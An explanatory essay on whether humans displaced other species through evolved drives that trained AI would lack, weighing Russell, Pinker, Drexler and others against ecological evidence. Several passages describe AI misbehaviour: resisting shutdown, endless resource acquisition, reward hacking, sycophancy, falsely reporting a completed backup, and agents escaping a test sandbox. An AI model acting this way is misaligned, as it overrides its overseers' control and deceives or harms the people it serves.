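# Does human expansion at other species' expense come from evolved drives that trained AI would lack?

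## What is the dispute about?

Humans have displaced most of the large wild animals that once lived alongside them, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a warning. They argue that machines more capable than people might treat people roughly as people have treated other animals. Critics reply that humans expand because natural selection left them with drives to do so, and that a machine that never evolved need not have them. Defenders of the warning answer that the origin of the drives hardly matters, because land, energy and money help with almost any goal, so a capable machine with goals would have a reason to acquire them too. Much of the disagreement is about why humans expanded at other species' expense.

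Nobody in the debate disputes the scale of human expansion. In Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), Hannah Ritchie and Fiona Spooner put humans, their livestock and their pets at 95% of the total weight of the world's mammals. Wild mammals, including whales, make up the other 5%. The figure somewhat overstates how much people have displaced wild mammals, because much of the human and livestock weight was added with fertiliser, fossil fuels and fast-growing crops rather than by replacing wild animals one for one. But the total weight of wild mammals has also fallen. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate that it was about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s and is less than half of that now, though the historical data are thin. The general term for what causes such losses is encroachment,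 which means taking land, food or other resources that another species depends on, whether or not anyone intends harm.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Although gorillas are far stronger than people, their species now has, in Russell's words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines, or whether their fate would depend on the machines as the gorillas' fate depends on humans.

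The thought is older than computers. Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*

Russell (2022) summarizes the reasoning in *If We Succeed*: intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans will have to retain power forever over things more powerful than themselves. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

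That argument is about ability, but whether machines would displace us also depends on what they would pursue. People could wipe out the remaining gorillas, yet some people spend their working lives guarding them. The human case can help us predict what machines would do only if we know why humans displaced other species.

The comparison has other weak points. Carlsmith (2021) takes the danger seriously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* but calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees, so a gap in intelligence is evidently not enough. It is also debatable whether "intelligence" is the right name for what gave humans their power, since a single person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith gives more weight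 to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. At that stage of the argument, Carlsmith leaves open whether people will control enough of them.

### Two readings of the human case

One explanation, the drive reading, is that humans expanded because they inherited expansionist drives. An evolved drive is a lasting motivation, such as hunger, sexual desire or status-seeking, that exists because it helped ancestors leave offspring. Ancestors who wanted more food, mates and status tended to leave more descendants, who still wanted more once they had ploughs and rifles.

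Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a recent version of the theory behind this reading. A living thing must keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself or it dies, and lineages that were bad at this died out. The survivors have internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that bites into a poisonous berry tastes the bitterness and spits it out before the poison can kill it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such history, so Heylighen concludes that they lack any intrinsic motivation to preserve themselves, dominate others or compete for resources.

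Biologists distinguish two kinds of cause that are easy to confuse. The proximate cause of a behaviour is the mechanism or motive that produces it now, and the ultimate cause is the evolutionary reason that mechanism exists. People eat because food tastes good (the proximate cause), and food tastes good because ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food left more children (the ultimate cause). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that we do not eat "as part of an elaborate plot to have more children". An evolved mechanism can also produce behaviour that does not help people survive or reproduce. In an interview quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell gives the example of drug addiction, in which a chemical hijacks the reward system that normally steers people towards food and company.

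The argument that trained AI would lack the drives behind human expansion depends on the ultimate cause of those drives, the reason they evolved. If humans are acquisitive only because acquisitiveness once helped their ancestors leave more offspring, then a trained AI, which has no ancestors, has no obvious source for the trait.

The rival account, the instrumental reading, starts from what resources are useful for. It distinguishes between final and instrumental goals. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a blogger who wants as many subscribers as possible and so tries to write an insightful post. The post is an instrumental goal, and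 the subscribers are the final goal unless the blogger wants them for the advertising income. In that case the subscribers are an instrumental goal too, and the final goal is whatever the blogger ultimately wants for its own sake.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), this would let us predict some things about an agent without knowing any of its final goals, provided it is at least minimally rational about means. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a machine could seek money without being greedy, because money helps with most objectives, and that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off on the way.

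On the instrumental reading, most human encroachment happens because resources help people pursue whatever goals they have, and because people are able to take them. For example, a farmer might clear forest at the edge of a gorilla range to pay for a child's schooling. The farmer has nothing against gorillas and may not want land for its own sake, but the land is useful and the gorillas cannot prevent the clearing.

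The two readings can overlap, as the farmer's case shows. Caring about one's children is one of the strongest candidates for an evolved drive, so an evolved drive may supply the farmer's final goal while clearing the forest is purely a means to it. The readings differ on whether beings with the same abilities but quite different final goals would have taken about as much. Someone who holds the drive reading expects that they would have taken much less, while someone who holds the instrumental reading expects a similar total, with perhaps different things built on the land.

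### What depends on the choice

If human expansion comes from evolved drives, the gorilla comparison fails for a machine without those drives. Boudry (2025) makes this objection in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular essay on his paper with Friederich. He argues that natural selection produced both humans and gorillas but not machines, and that intelligence alone does not determine an entity's aims. Two equally intelligent entities could have entirely different aims, or none.

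This would not make every machine safe, because AI might still acquire such drives in another way. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among companies and armed forces already amounts to natural selection among AI systems, and would give them selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich think that selfish traits do not follow from this competition while people control which systems get built and copied. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for systems that escape such control and reproduce on their own.

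If the instrumental reading is right, the comparison may still hold, because that reading doesn't depend on ancestry. But the machine must have goals in the relevant sense, and Heylighen denies that language models do, arguing that their goals come from the user's prompt. Taking resources must also serve those goals better than trading for them or doing without. The machine must lack any strong aversion to taking what others need, and it must keep acquiring resources well after it has enough for the job. Russell expects acquisition to continue without limit. That is a substantial extra claim, and the usefulness of resources isn't enough to establish it, since almost everyone has a use for a bucket of water but few people want a reservoir.

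So a critic who shows that AI has no evolved drives has answered only one of the two versions of the warning. Conversely, a proof that resources are useful to almost any agent would not show that humans took them for that reason.

### Dominance and displacement

The word "dominance" causes much confusion in this debate because it has two meanings. In the study of animal behaviour, it usually means rank over members of one's own group. Male elephants fight for it, since the strongest get to mate. In writing about conservation, it often means that one species has crowded out the rest. When the biologist Ron Milo speaks of "humanity's dominance over wildlife" in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), he is referring to the shrinking combined weight of wild mammals, not rank. Boudry and Friederich use both senses within a few pages, calling *Homo sapiens*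 the "dominant species on earth" and saying that evolved creatures may have "a hunger for dominance and power".

It is clearer to use "dominance" for rank within a group and "displacement" for driving out other species, the result of encroachment that goes far enough. Neither implies the other. A bull elephant can win every fight without driving out another species. Kudzu, a fast-growing vine that people introduced to the American South, smothers other plants but has no social ranks.

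Evidence about whether a being seeks rank is therefore weak evidence about whether it takes resources that others need, and vice versa. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued, partly from the examples of elephants and orangutans, that AI would not seek rank. Such arguments do not by themselves show that AI would not take resources other beings need. The two behaviours could still be linked in humans, because people who compete for status buy bigger houses and eat more beef, and both take land. But that link needs its own evidence.

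### Where an AI system's tendencies come from

Present-day AI systems did not inherit whatever goals they have from ancestors that survived and reproduced. For language models, two stages of training matter most here.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text written mostly by people. It learns, for example, what is likely to follow "preheat the oven to" in a recipe, and it learns to make similar predictions across an enormous range of writing. To predict what people write, it has to learn a lot about how they think and what they want. People disagree about whether it also comes to want those things. Heylighen thinks language models do absorb human values in this way, and finds that reassuring.

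Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it scores well on a reward signal. Similarly, a child who is paid for a tidy room will tidy more often, but may also shove more toys under the bed, because the payment depends on how the room looks. Rewards in AI training are also stand-ins for what the designers want, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain them.

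A trained motive is a stable tendency that an AI system develops through training to pursue or avoid something. The term applies whether or not the system feels anything. Trained motives are the AI counterpart to evolved drives. Both readings have to account for them, because training might produce a motive to acquire resources without any natural selection, or an aversion to acquiring them that outweighs their usefulness.

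Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose which variants to keep and copy, as with dogs or crops. Breeders did not want dogs that attack their owners, and most dogs do not. The comparison is mostly comforting, but Boudry adds that dogs still bite occasionally because breeders have only partly replaced the wolf's traits. Language models have no wild ancestor, but they are trained on a very large body of text by evolved creatures, a fair amount of it about acquiring land, money and rank.

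## Why might a machine that never evolved have no wish to expand?

Critics who reject the gorilla comparison on evolutionary grounds rarely write out every step of their argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans displace other species because they have drives to reproduce, dominate and acquire.
2. Natural selection built those drives.
3. AI systems are not products of natural selection.
4. Training need not give AI systems such drives.
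5. So the human case gives no reason to expect AI to expand.

The conclusion concerns only the human case, so there may be other reasons to expect AI to expand. Even so, premise 4 is too weak to support that conclusion. If training could install human-like drives but need not, the human record would still be a fair warning about any system that acquired them. Supporters of the argument therefore have to make the stronger claim that ordinary training usually leaves such drives out. The definition of intelligence can't settle this, because it is a claim about how training works.

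### Intelligence without a goal

In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Zador and the computer scientist LeCun treat intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and use it towards a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals, it came from natural selection, which favoured intelligence because it helped them survive and breed. Horns helped too, but people don't generally think horns make an animal want to rule. Zador and LeCun suggest that people connect intelligence with domination because cleverness helped our primate ancestors gain rank, and so have offspring.

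This is a good argument that a very intelligent machine could lack any wish to expand. But Zador and LeCun go further when they write that intelligence in AI can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that developers can set a system's goals accurately. They also conclude that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not need one, but a trait can be learned without being needed, as when children pick up a regional accent from the people around them.

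In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that human reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition. A designed system, he says, could "just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. He likens the fear that AI would treat humans as humans have treated other animals to the worry that jets, which already outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

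Zador and LeCun write almost entirely about dominance, but Pinker also mentions amassing resources, a drive that could lead directly to encroachment. His argument allows for machines with goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as control that reduces the gap between the current state and a goal state, which even a thermostat does. He claims that machine goals need not include the ones natural selection gave us.

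The weak point in Pinker's argument is his claim that an AI could "just as easily" be a shmoo. He shows that no law forces intelligent systems to become conquerors, but he gives no evidence that AI training is as likely to produce a shmoo as something more acquisitive. He observed that no AI program had made a move towards taking over its lab, but this was weak evidence in 2018, when the leading programs captioned photographs and played board games and had no means of taking over anything.

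Pinker has kept to his position, calling most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), a reply to a blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. Among other things, Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) answered Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to AI. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that researchers have found a general factor of cognitive ability in rats and primates as well as in people. He may well be right, but this part of the exchange is about whether AI will outclass humans, and a machine could be far more capable than any person and still have no wish to expand.

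Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and then kills the remaining humans because they are in the way. Pinker plainly finds this absurd. He has criticized other AI dystopias for wrongly attributing "alpha-male psychology" to machines, but that objection does not answer this scenario, because the AI wants the space and need not want to rank above anyone.

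### What elephants and orangutans can tell us

Zador and LeCun use elephants and orangutans to argue that an animal can be intelligent without seeking rank. Male elephants fight for rank, but female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females do not seek rank, and the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

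The elephant comparison is reasonable, if brief, evidence about rank. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so intelligence probably isn't what makes the males fight. But the comparison does little to explain why one species displaces others. Female elephants with no hierarchy still strip bark and push over trees that other animals use. Similarly, testosterone explains very little about why fishing fleets drown dolphins in their nets, though it may help explain why a bull elephant charges a rival.

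The same problem affects a suggestion by Pinker that Shermer (2017) quotes with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Pinker thought that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. But women eat food from the same ploughed fields as men, so the lack of a wish to dominate would do little to protect the species living on land cleared for new fields.

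The examples also weaken premise 1. Elephants, orangutans and gorillas are products of natural selection, as humans are. They get hungry, they want mates, and the males compete for them. Yet none of these species has displaced most of the large mammals around it. Because all these animals have evolved drives, the drives alone cannot explain why humans became dominant and gorillas did not. The difference must lie largely in what humans can do.

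A defender of premise 1 can reply that evolved drives are still necessary for expansion. Greater capability lets a species expand further, but without the drives it would not expand at all. On this view, AI would be very capable but have no motive to expand. The reply holds if evolved drives are the only possible motive. On the instrumental reading they are not, because any goal that more resources would serve could also motivate expansion.

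### What selection acts on in machine learning

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the most detailed defence of premises 3 and 4 in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He accepts that AI systems undergo selection but argues that it is very different from natural selection, which acts on whole organisms. An organism that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so all the ancestors of every living thing survived long enough to reproduce. Self-preservation therefore came first, and animal intelligence developed to serve it.

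In machine learning, developers and their algorithms choose among network designs, training procedures, datasets and parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour), and keep whatever makes the model better at its tasks. The main algorithm, gradient descent, measures how far the model's output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Even a bad intermediate version is useful for training, because its errors show which way to adjust the parameters. A model never has to keep itself running to reach the next round.

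Drexler adds that it is often unclear what a survival drive would protect. What looks like one AI system may be dozens of models that software starts for a particular job and then shuts down. Many copies of a model can also share updates based on what each has encountered, so knowledge persists even if no individual copy does. Drexler thinks this process yields "responsive agency" by default, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Even reinforcement learning need not change that, because training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

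Drexler claims less than his title suggests. He grants that AI systems could have organism-like drives if someone designed them that way, and that some selective pressures might produce them. He adds that language models learn from text about people who want to go on living and who pursue power and resources, and that the models can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He regards such tendencies as contingent on particular choices in training and design, whereas an animal's drives are foundational because evolution organised the whole animal around them. If he is right, developers should find an AI system's tendencies much easier to change than breeders have found those of dogs.

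A machine that was never trained to survive might plausibly have no survival motive, but it could still acquire one as a by-product of other training. Selection produces by-products, as Drexler notes of biology. When developers train agents on long tasks, they reinforce the attempts that finish, which excludes those that run out of time or memory. An agent could therefore develop a habit of securing plenty of both, even if no one ever scored it on its own persistence. That motive would come from training rather than evolution. Researchers would have to study trained systems to find out whether this happens.

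### Self-maintenance and borrowed goals

Heylighen traces drives to autopoiesis, or self-production, the constant rebuilding that keeps a living thing alive. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to a water hole, whereas a drying river does nothing to refill itself. AI is like the river in this respect. If the electricity fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply, because the data centre's staff and equipment do that.

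Competition then makes self-maintenance more aggressive. Organisms that depend on the same scarce food do better if they take as much as they can and keep others away from it. In social animals this leads to pecking orders, in which the strongest eats first. Heylighen thinks the same instinct explains why people compete for wealth, power and status. His account goes further than Zador and LeCun's because it traces both taking resources and pursuing rank to one origin.

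Heylighen argues that AI systems face nearly the opposite pressure. People keep the systems that are useful to them, which favours submissive and even sycophantic ones. He worries that chatbots will reinforce unstable users' delusions. Drexler likewise expects more harm from AI that is too good at pleasing people than from AI that competes with them for survival.

Heylighen adds that because an AI system takes its goals from its user, it can at most set itself subgoals that serve them. This describes a chatbot answering a question better than an agent with a continuing job. If a company tells an agent to keep its website online, a competent agent would arrange backup power because the task depends on it, even though the agent has no metabolism and nothing to gain. Goals taken from someone else are also not necessarily less harmful than one's own. A logger on a day wage cuts down trees in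 pursuit of someone else's goal.

Heylighen makes the stronger claim that a language model that has absorbed human values would not find a monstrous means to an ordinary end plausible in the first place. This claim is also the core of his case against instrumental convergence. He and Drexler both defend premise 4, but they disagree about what models learn from human text. Heylighen expects it to teach mostly acceptable conduct, because authors write for readers and public documents generally condemn theft and murder. Drexler sees the same text as a source of power-seeking. Both may be right, since a biography of a ruthless industrialist can teach a reader both how to corner a market and that people disapprove of it.

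### Two senses of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames much of the fear of AI on the use of the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures, Boudry argues, have drives that persist across situations, that they cannot bargain away, and that come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it. On this view, digital systems have no self, and their "goals" are narrow targets that change with the context.

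Boudry's test for real deception is whether the system has anything at stake. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception helps its genes spread. Boudry argues that once a language model is in use, its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools people, so its deception is only apparent. This is slightly overstated, because developers decide which models to keep and retrain partly by how they behave. The distinction also matters less to the person deceived than Boudry suggests. If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up a user's files, the user can still lose them, whether or not the agent had anything to gain.

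Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) argues more bluntly that a computer only follows instructions, so when an AI system seems to pursue a goal, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". One commenter asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can evidently give rise to beings with desires. Behaviour that comes from training can also still be harmful, just as jealousy can be harmful even though it comes from evolution.

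In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares proposed a behavioural definition of wanting, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it despite obstacles, whether or not it has feelings or anything at stake. He argued that any system able to finish long and difficult tasks will have to want things in roughly this sense. Suppose someone asks an agent to organise a conference, and then the venue floods and the main speaker cancels. An agent that can reliably organise conferences has to keep working around such setbacks, and so behaves as if it wanted the conference to happen. If Soares is right, Boudry's second kind of goal becomes harder to tell from the first as tasks get longer. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that the length of task agents can handle has been doubling about every seven months.

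The counter-reply is that such wanting can be confined to the task, so an agent can be very persistent without having any lasting drive. If the agent were next told to organise a funeral, it would pursue that just as persistently and drop the conference. A chess program overcomes almost any defence, yet it does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

This seems right about what the agent wants, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do to get it. A chess program can only make moves in its game, whereas the conference agent has email, a budget and access to the web. Even if its goal ends with the conference, it could persuade a hotel to cancel someone's wedding along the way. Another of Boudry's readers raised an actual case in which OpenAI's agents had a limited task in a cybersecurity evaluation, yet got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face,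 a platform for sharing AI models.

### Where the objections land

Few people in this debate dispute premise 2. Hendrycks disputes premise 3, arguing that companies and armed forces are already subjecting AI systems to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich defend the premise by comparing AI development to domestication.

There are two kinds of objection to premise 4. One is that training may make an AI want to acquire things, either because it learns this from human text or because acquiring things helps it score well. The other is that developers cannot rule this out just because an AI behaves well in training. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want today might not do so if it became more capable. He compares this to human evolution, in which our ancestors' desires reliably led to children until their descendants invented contraception and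 could satisfy those desires without having children.

The argument from instrumental convergence, which Russell used against LeCun in a 2019 exchange, is different because someone can make it and still accept all five steps. Having a reason to acquire resources does not necessarily mean that a machine would take enough to displace anyone.

The remaining premise, premise 1, is at best incomplete if people clear forests and drain wetlands mainly as a means to ordinary ends. Human expansion would then be some evidence for the instrumental argument. We can check this, at least in part, by looking at what people take from other species and what they use it for.

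## What leads humans to encroach on other species?

People harm other species mainly by farming, fishing, hunting and logging. Ecologists call such physical pressures on wildlife direct drivers. Indirect drivers, such as population growth, rising incomes, new technology and people's values, lead to the direct ones. The evidence about direct drivers is much better because they are easier to measure.

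### How ecologists rank the causes

The best-known ranking of the causes of biodiversity loss is in *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on nature for its member states. The report ranks changes in land and sea use first, followed by direct exploitation (taking wild animals and plants, as in fishing, hunting and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species.

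Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, used the literature review behind that assessment as the basis for a statistical test. They started with 45,162 studies, read 575 in full and kept 163 that compared at least two of the five drivers. They required comparisons because researchers study climate change more often than the other drivers, so counting papers would have raised its rank.

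They then treated each study as a set of matches between drivers. If a study found that pollution did more harm to a river than invasive species did, pollution scored 1 and invasive species scored 0, with half a point each for a tie. A global study counted 15 times as much as a local one, and aspects of biodiversity that few studies covered got extra weight. Each driver's final score ranged from 0, for losing every match, to 4, for winning them all.

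Changes in land and sea use ranked first and direct exploitation second, but the difference between them was far from statistically significant (P = 0.92). Both did significantly more harm than climate change (P = 0.034 and P = 0.040) and invasive species (P < 0.0001). Pollution ranked third, ahead of climate change, whereas IPBES ranked climate change ahead of pollution. The two rankings otherwise agree, but this isn't independent confirmation because both are based on the same review.

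The order of causes also differs between land and sea. Land use ranked significantly ahead of exploitation on land, while exploitation ranked first in the sea, followed by climate change. Climate change ranked last as a cause of changes in population size, but first as a cause of changes in which species live together in a place. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order. Most of the studies covered only the period since 1970, and far more studies covered vertebrates than plants or insects. Exploitation may rank a little too high as a cause of population declines because researchers tend to monitor the species that people exploit.

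Still, the top-ranked causes mostly involve getting food. According to Jaureguiberry and colleagues, land-use change is mainly the rapid spread of cropland and livestock farming and their more intensive management. Much of the exploitation is fishing and hunting.

The ranking doesn't explain why people want so much land, fish and timber. IPBES's *Transformative Change Assessment* (2025) names three underlying causes: people's disconnection from nature and their domination of it and of each other, the concentration of power and wealth, and a preference for short-term, individual and material gains. These expert judgements about whole societies are much harder to test than a claim that pollution harms a river more than an invasive mussel.

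### Why gorillas are in decline

Nearly all the world's gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which live in the forests of western Central Africa. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) estimated that there were about 362,000 of them in 2013. The estimate came from 61,000 person-days of fieldwork at 59 sites, where teams counted the nests that gorillas build each night. It was much higher than earlier estimates, but 19.4% lower than the paper's figure for 2005.

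Maisels, Bergl and Williamson (2016), in *Gorilla gorilla*, assessed the western gorilla for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of extinction risk. They named hunting for meat as the main cause of decline, Ebola as the second, and habitat loss as an emerging major threat. Ebola killed about 95% of the gorillas in the worst-hit places. These deaths were not encroachment, although people who hunt the survivors make recovery much slower.

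Hunting became worse largely because of logging. Until the mid-1990s, much of the gorillas' range was roadless forest with few people. Governments have since allocated almost all the unprotected dry-land forest to logging companies. The companies' roads let hunters in and let traffickers carry meat out to towns, where it sells for high prices. Logging jobs also attract people. The felling itself is apparently not the main problem, because gorillas can live at high densities in well-managed logging concessions.

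The field data fit this account well. Strindberg and colleagues found that the best predictor of gorilla density was whether a site had wildlife guards. Gorillas became steadily scarcer closer to roads at sites without guards, but slightly more common closer to roads at sites with them. Gorillas were also more common where local people had a taboo against eating them, though only about 5% of sites had such a taboo. Governments may tend to post guards where there are already many gorillas, so the comparison probably exaggerates the guards' effect. But the contrast between guarded and unguarded roads is hard to explain without hunting.

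People hunt wild animals both for food and for sale. *Protected Areas in Tropical Africa* reports that subsistence hunting was a severe threat at 42% of the 98 parks and reserves it covers, and commercial hunting at 41%. *Long-Term Urban Market Dynamics Reveal Increased Bushmeat Carcass Volume despite Economic Growth* attributes the growth of the bushmeat trade to guns, logging roads, a shortage of other protein and fast-growing cities. Some of the demand goes beyond need. Experts consulted for *A participatory expert-based risk assessment to inform zoonotic disease surveillance in Cameroon* described great ape meat as a coveted treat in cities such as Yaoundé and Douala, even though selling it is illegal.

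War has caused much of the decline of Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) describes how armed groups took control of small mines deep in the forest, far from any village. The miners and fighters hunted for food and preferred large animals because they provide more meat. Gorillas move in groups on the ground, so they are easy to track and shoot.

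Mongabay's *New survey nearly doubles Grauer's gorilla population but threats remain* (2021) reports a revised estimate of 6,800 Grauer's gorillas, including those in community forests that had been too dangerous to survey in 2016. Plumptre and colleagues' earlier estimate, a fall from 16,900 before the war to 3,800, was too pessimistic. The decline is still severe, at roughly 60% over about 20 years according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026).

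Mountain gorillas have done much better. Their numbers have risen from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. A Ugandan wildlife official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) said early results from a new census show further growth, and partly credited a scheme that shares tourism revenue with nearby communities. Mongabay's *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out of gorillas’ habitat* (2026) describes how people living beside one park have planted their own trees for firewood and medicine, so they have less need to go into the forest. These villagers presumably want fuel and income as much as anyone, but they can now get more of both without harming gorillas. The arrangement still carries a risk for gorillas, which can catch diseases from people who come close to them.

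### More people, or more per person?

Ecologists often write human impact as a product:

$$I = P \times A \times T$$

Here *P* is population, *A* is affluence (usually measured as economic output per person), and *T* is technology (the impact per unit of output). The formula is true by definition, so it can't show what causes what, but it helps separate the three factors.

In 2013 a team led by Fridolin Krausmann estimated how much of the world's potential plant growth people take, either by harvesting and burning plants or by replacing natural vegetation with something less productive. The share rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Over the same period, population grew about fourfold and economic output 17-fold, which means that output per person also grew about fourfold. Since the total take only doubled, each unit of output must have needed about an eighth as much plant growth as before:

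$$2 \approx 4 \times 4.25 \times 0.12$$

The amount of plant growth taken per person therefore fell by about half, mostly because crop yields rose. If that amount had stayed at its 1910 level, population growth alone would have pushed the total to about half of all potential plant growth. On this measure, population growth more than accounts for the increase.

But the three factors are not independent. The fertiliser that raised yields also helped feed the extra people, so the population might have been smaller without it. The measure also leaves out fishing, and a field sprayed with insecticide scores the same as one full of beetles if both produce the same crop.

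Diet also makes a large difference, so population growth explains much of the rise in total farmland but not why the total is so high. In 2018 Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated that meat, dairy, eggs and farmed fish use about 83% of the world's farmland but provide only 18% of its calories and 37% of its protein. They calculated that a world without animal products would need about 76% less farmland. The same number of people could eat well from far less land, although some herders on dry grassland have few other ways to make a living, and much of that land could not grow crops.

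Technology can either reduce the harm or increase it. Higher yields reduce the land needed to produce a meal, while guns and logging roads let one hunter kill more animals and sell them farther away.

Most of the effects recorded in *A systematic review of biodiversity and demographic change* were harmful, and the main factors were dense and growing populations. It is hard to tell from such findings whether the number of people matters or what they do, because crowded places also tend to have more roads and fewer forests. Places that people are leaving provide a better test.

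### What happens where people leave

Japan's population has been falling since about 2010. Uchida, Matanle and colleagues (2025), in *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan*, looked at whether wildlife was benefiting. They used records of birds, butterflies, fireflies, frogs and plants from 158 sites in the patchwork of rice fields, woods, ponds and villages between the country's mountains and its cities. The records covered 5 to 17 years from 2004. The human population had fallen at 64 sites, risen at 43 and shown no clear trend at 51.

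Even at sites where the human population was falling, every group of species declined except non-native plants, and most declined faster than at other sites. Wildlife was more stable where the human population was stable.

One reason is that buildings and roads stayed when people left. None of the 64 sites with shrinking populations lost urban land, and 17 gained some. Another reason is that many of the species depend on traditional farming. Frogs and fireflies, for example, use flooded rice fields, which dry out or become overgrown when farmers abandon them. Farmland shrank at 31 of these sites, but forest expanded at only 10.

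This doesn't show that large wild animals would fail to recover, because Uchida and colleagues did not study mammals or the mountain forests. Some evidence suggests that forest species benefit. *Effects of human depopulation and warming climate on bird populations in Japan* reports that forest specialists increased moderately, while open-country birds declined, especially quickly where there was more abandoned farmland.

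The area around Chernobyl is a more extreme case. After the nuclear accident in 1986, the Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. In 2015 Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues reported that elk, deer and wild boar were about as common in the Belarusian part of the evacuated area as in nature reserves in the region, and that wolves were more than seven times as common. Radiation presumably harms wolves, but the absence of people seems to have more than offset that harm.

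The two cases differ in what people stopped doing. Around Chernobyl, farming, building and most hunting ended almost at once. In Japan, the people who remained kept using much of the land, and some of the activities they gave up had helped wildlife. So the number of people in a place is a rather poor guide to how much they encroach on other species.

### The prehistoric extinctions

People were probably displacing large animals long before there were factories or markets. In 2024 Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted at least 161 species of large mammals that died out in the past 50,000 years, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survive. Scientists have argued for decades about whether hunting or climate change caused these extinctions.

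The timing of the large-animal extinctions is the best evidence that humans caused them. Australia lost most of its largest animals tens of thousands of years before the last ice age ended, and the Americas lost most of theirs around the time it ended, but in both places the losses followed the arrival of people. Australia lost about 88% of its large-mammal genera (groups of closely related species) and South America about 83%. Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for millions of years, lost only about 18%. Most of the animals that died out had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods.

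In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared the losses country by country and found that the severity of extinction closely followed the history of human settlement. They found only a weak link to climate, and only in Europe and Asia.

The case for climate is strongest in North America, where people spread across the continent just as the climate was changing sharply. Mathew Stewart and colleagues found in 2021 that the decline of large animals there matched a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago better than it matched the growth of the human population. There is also little direct evidence of hunting. In 2002 Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed 76 sites where other researchers had suggested that people killed or butchered now-extinct animals. They accepted only 14, all involving mammoths or mastodons.

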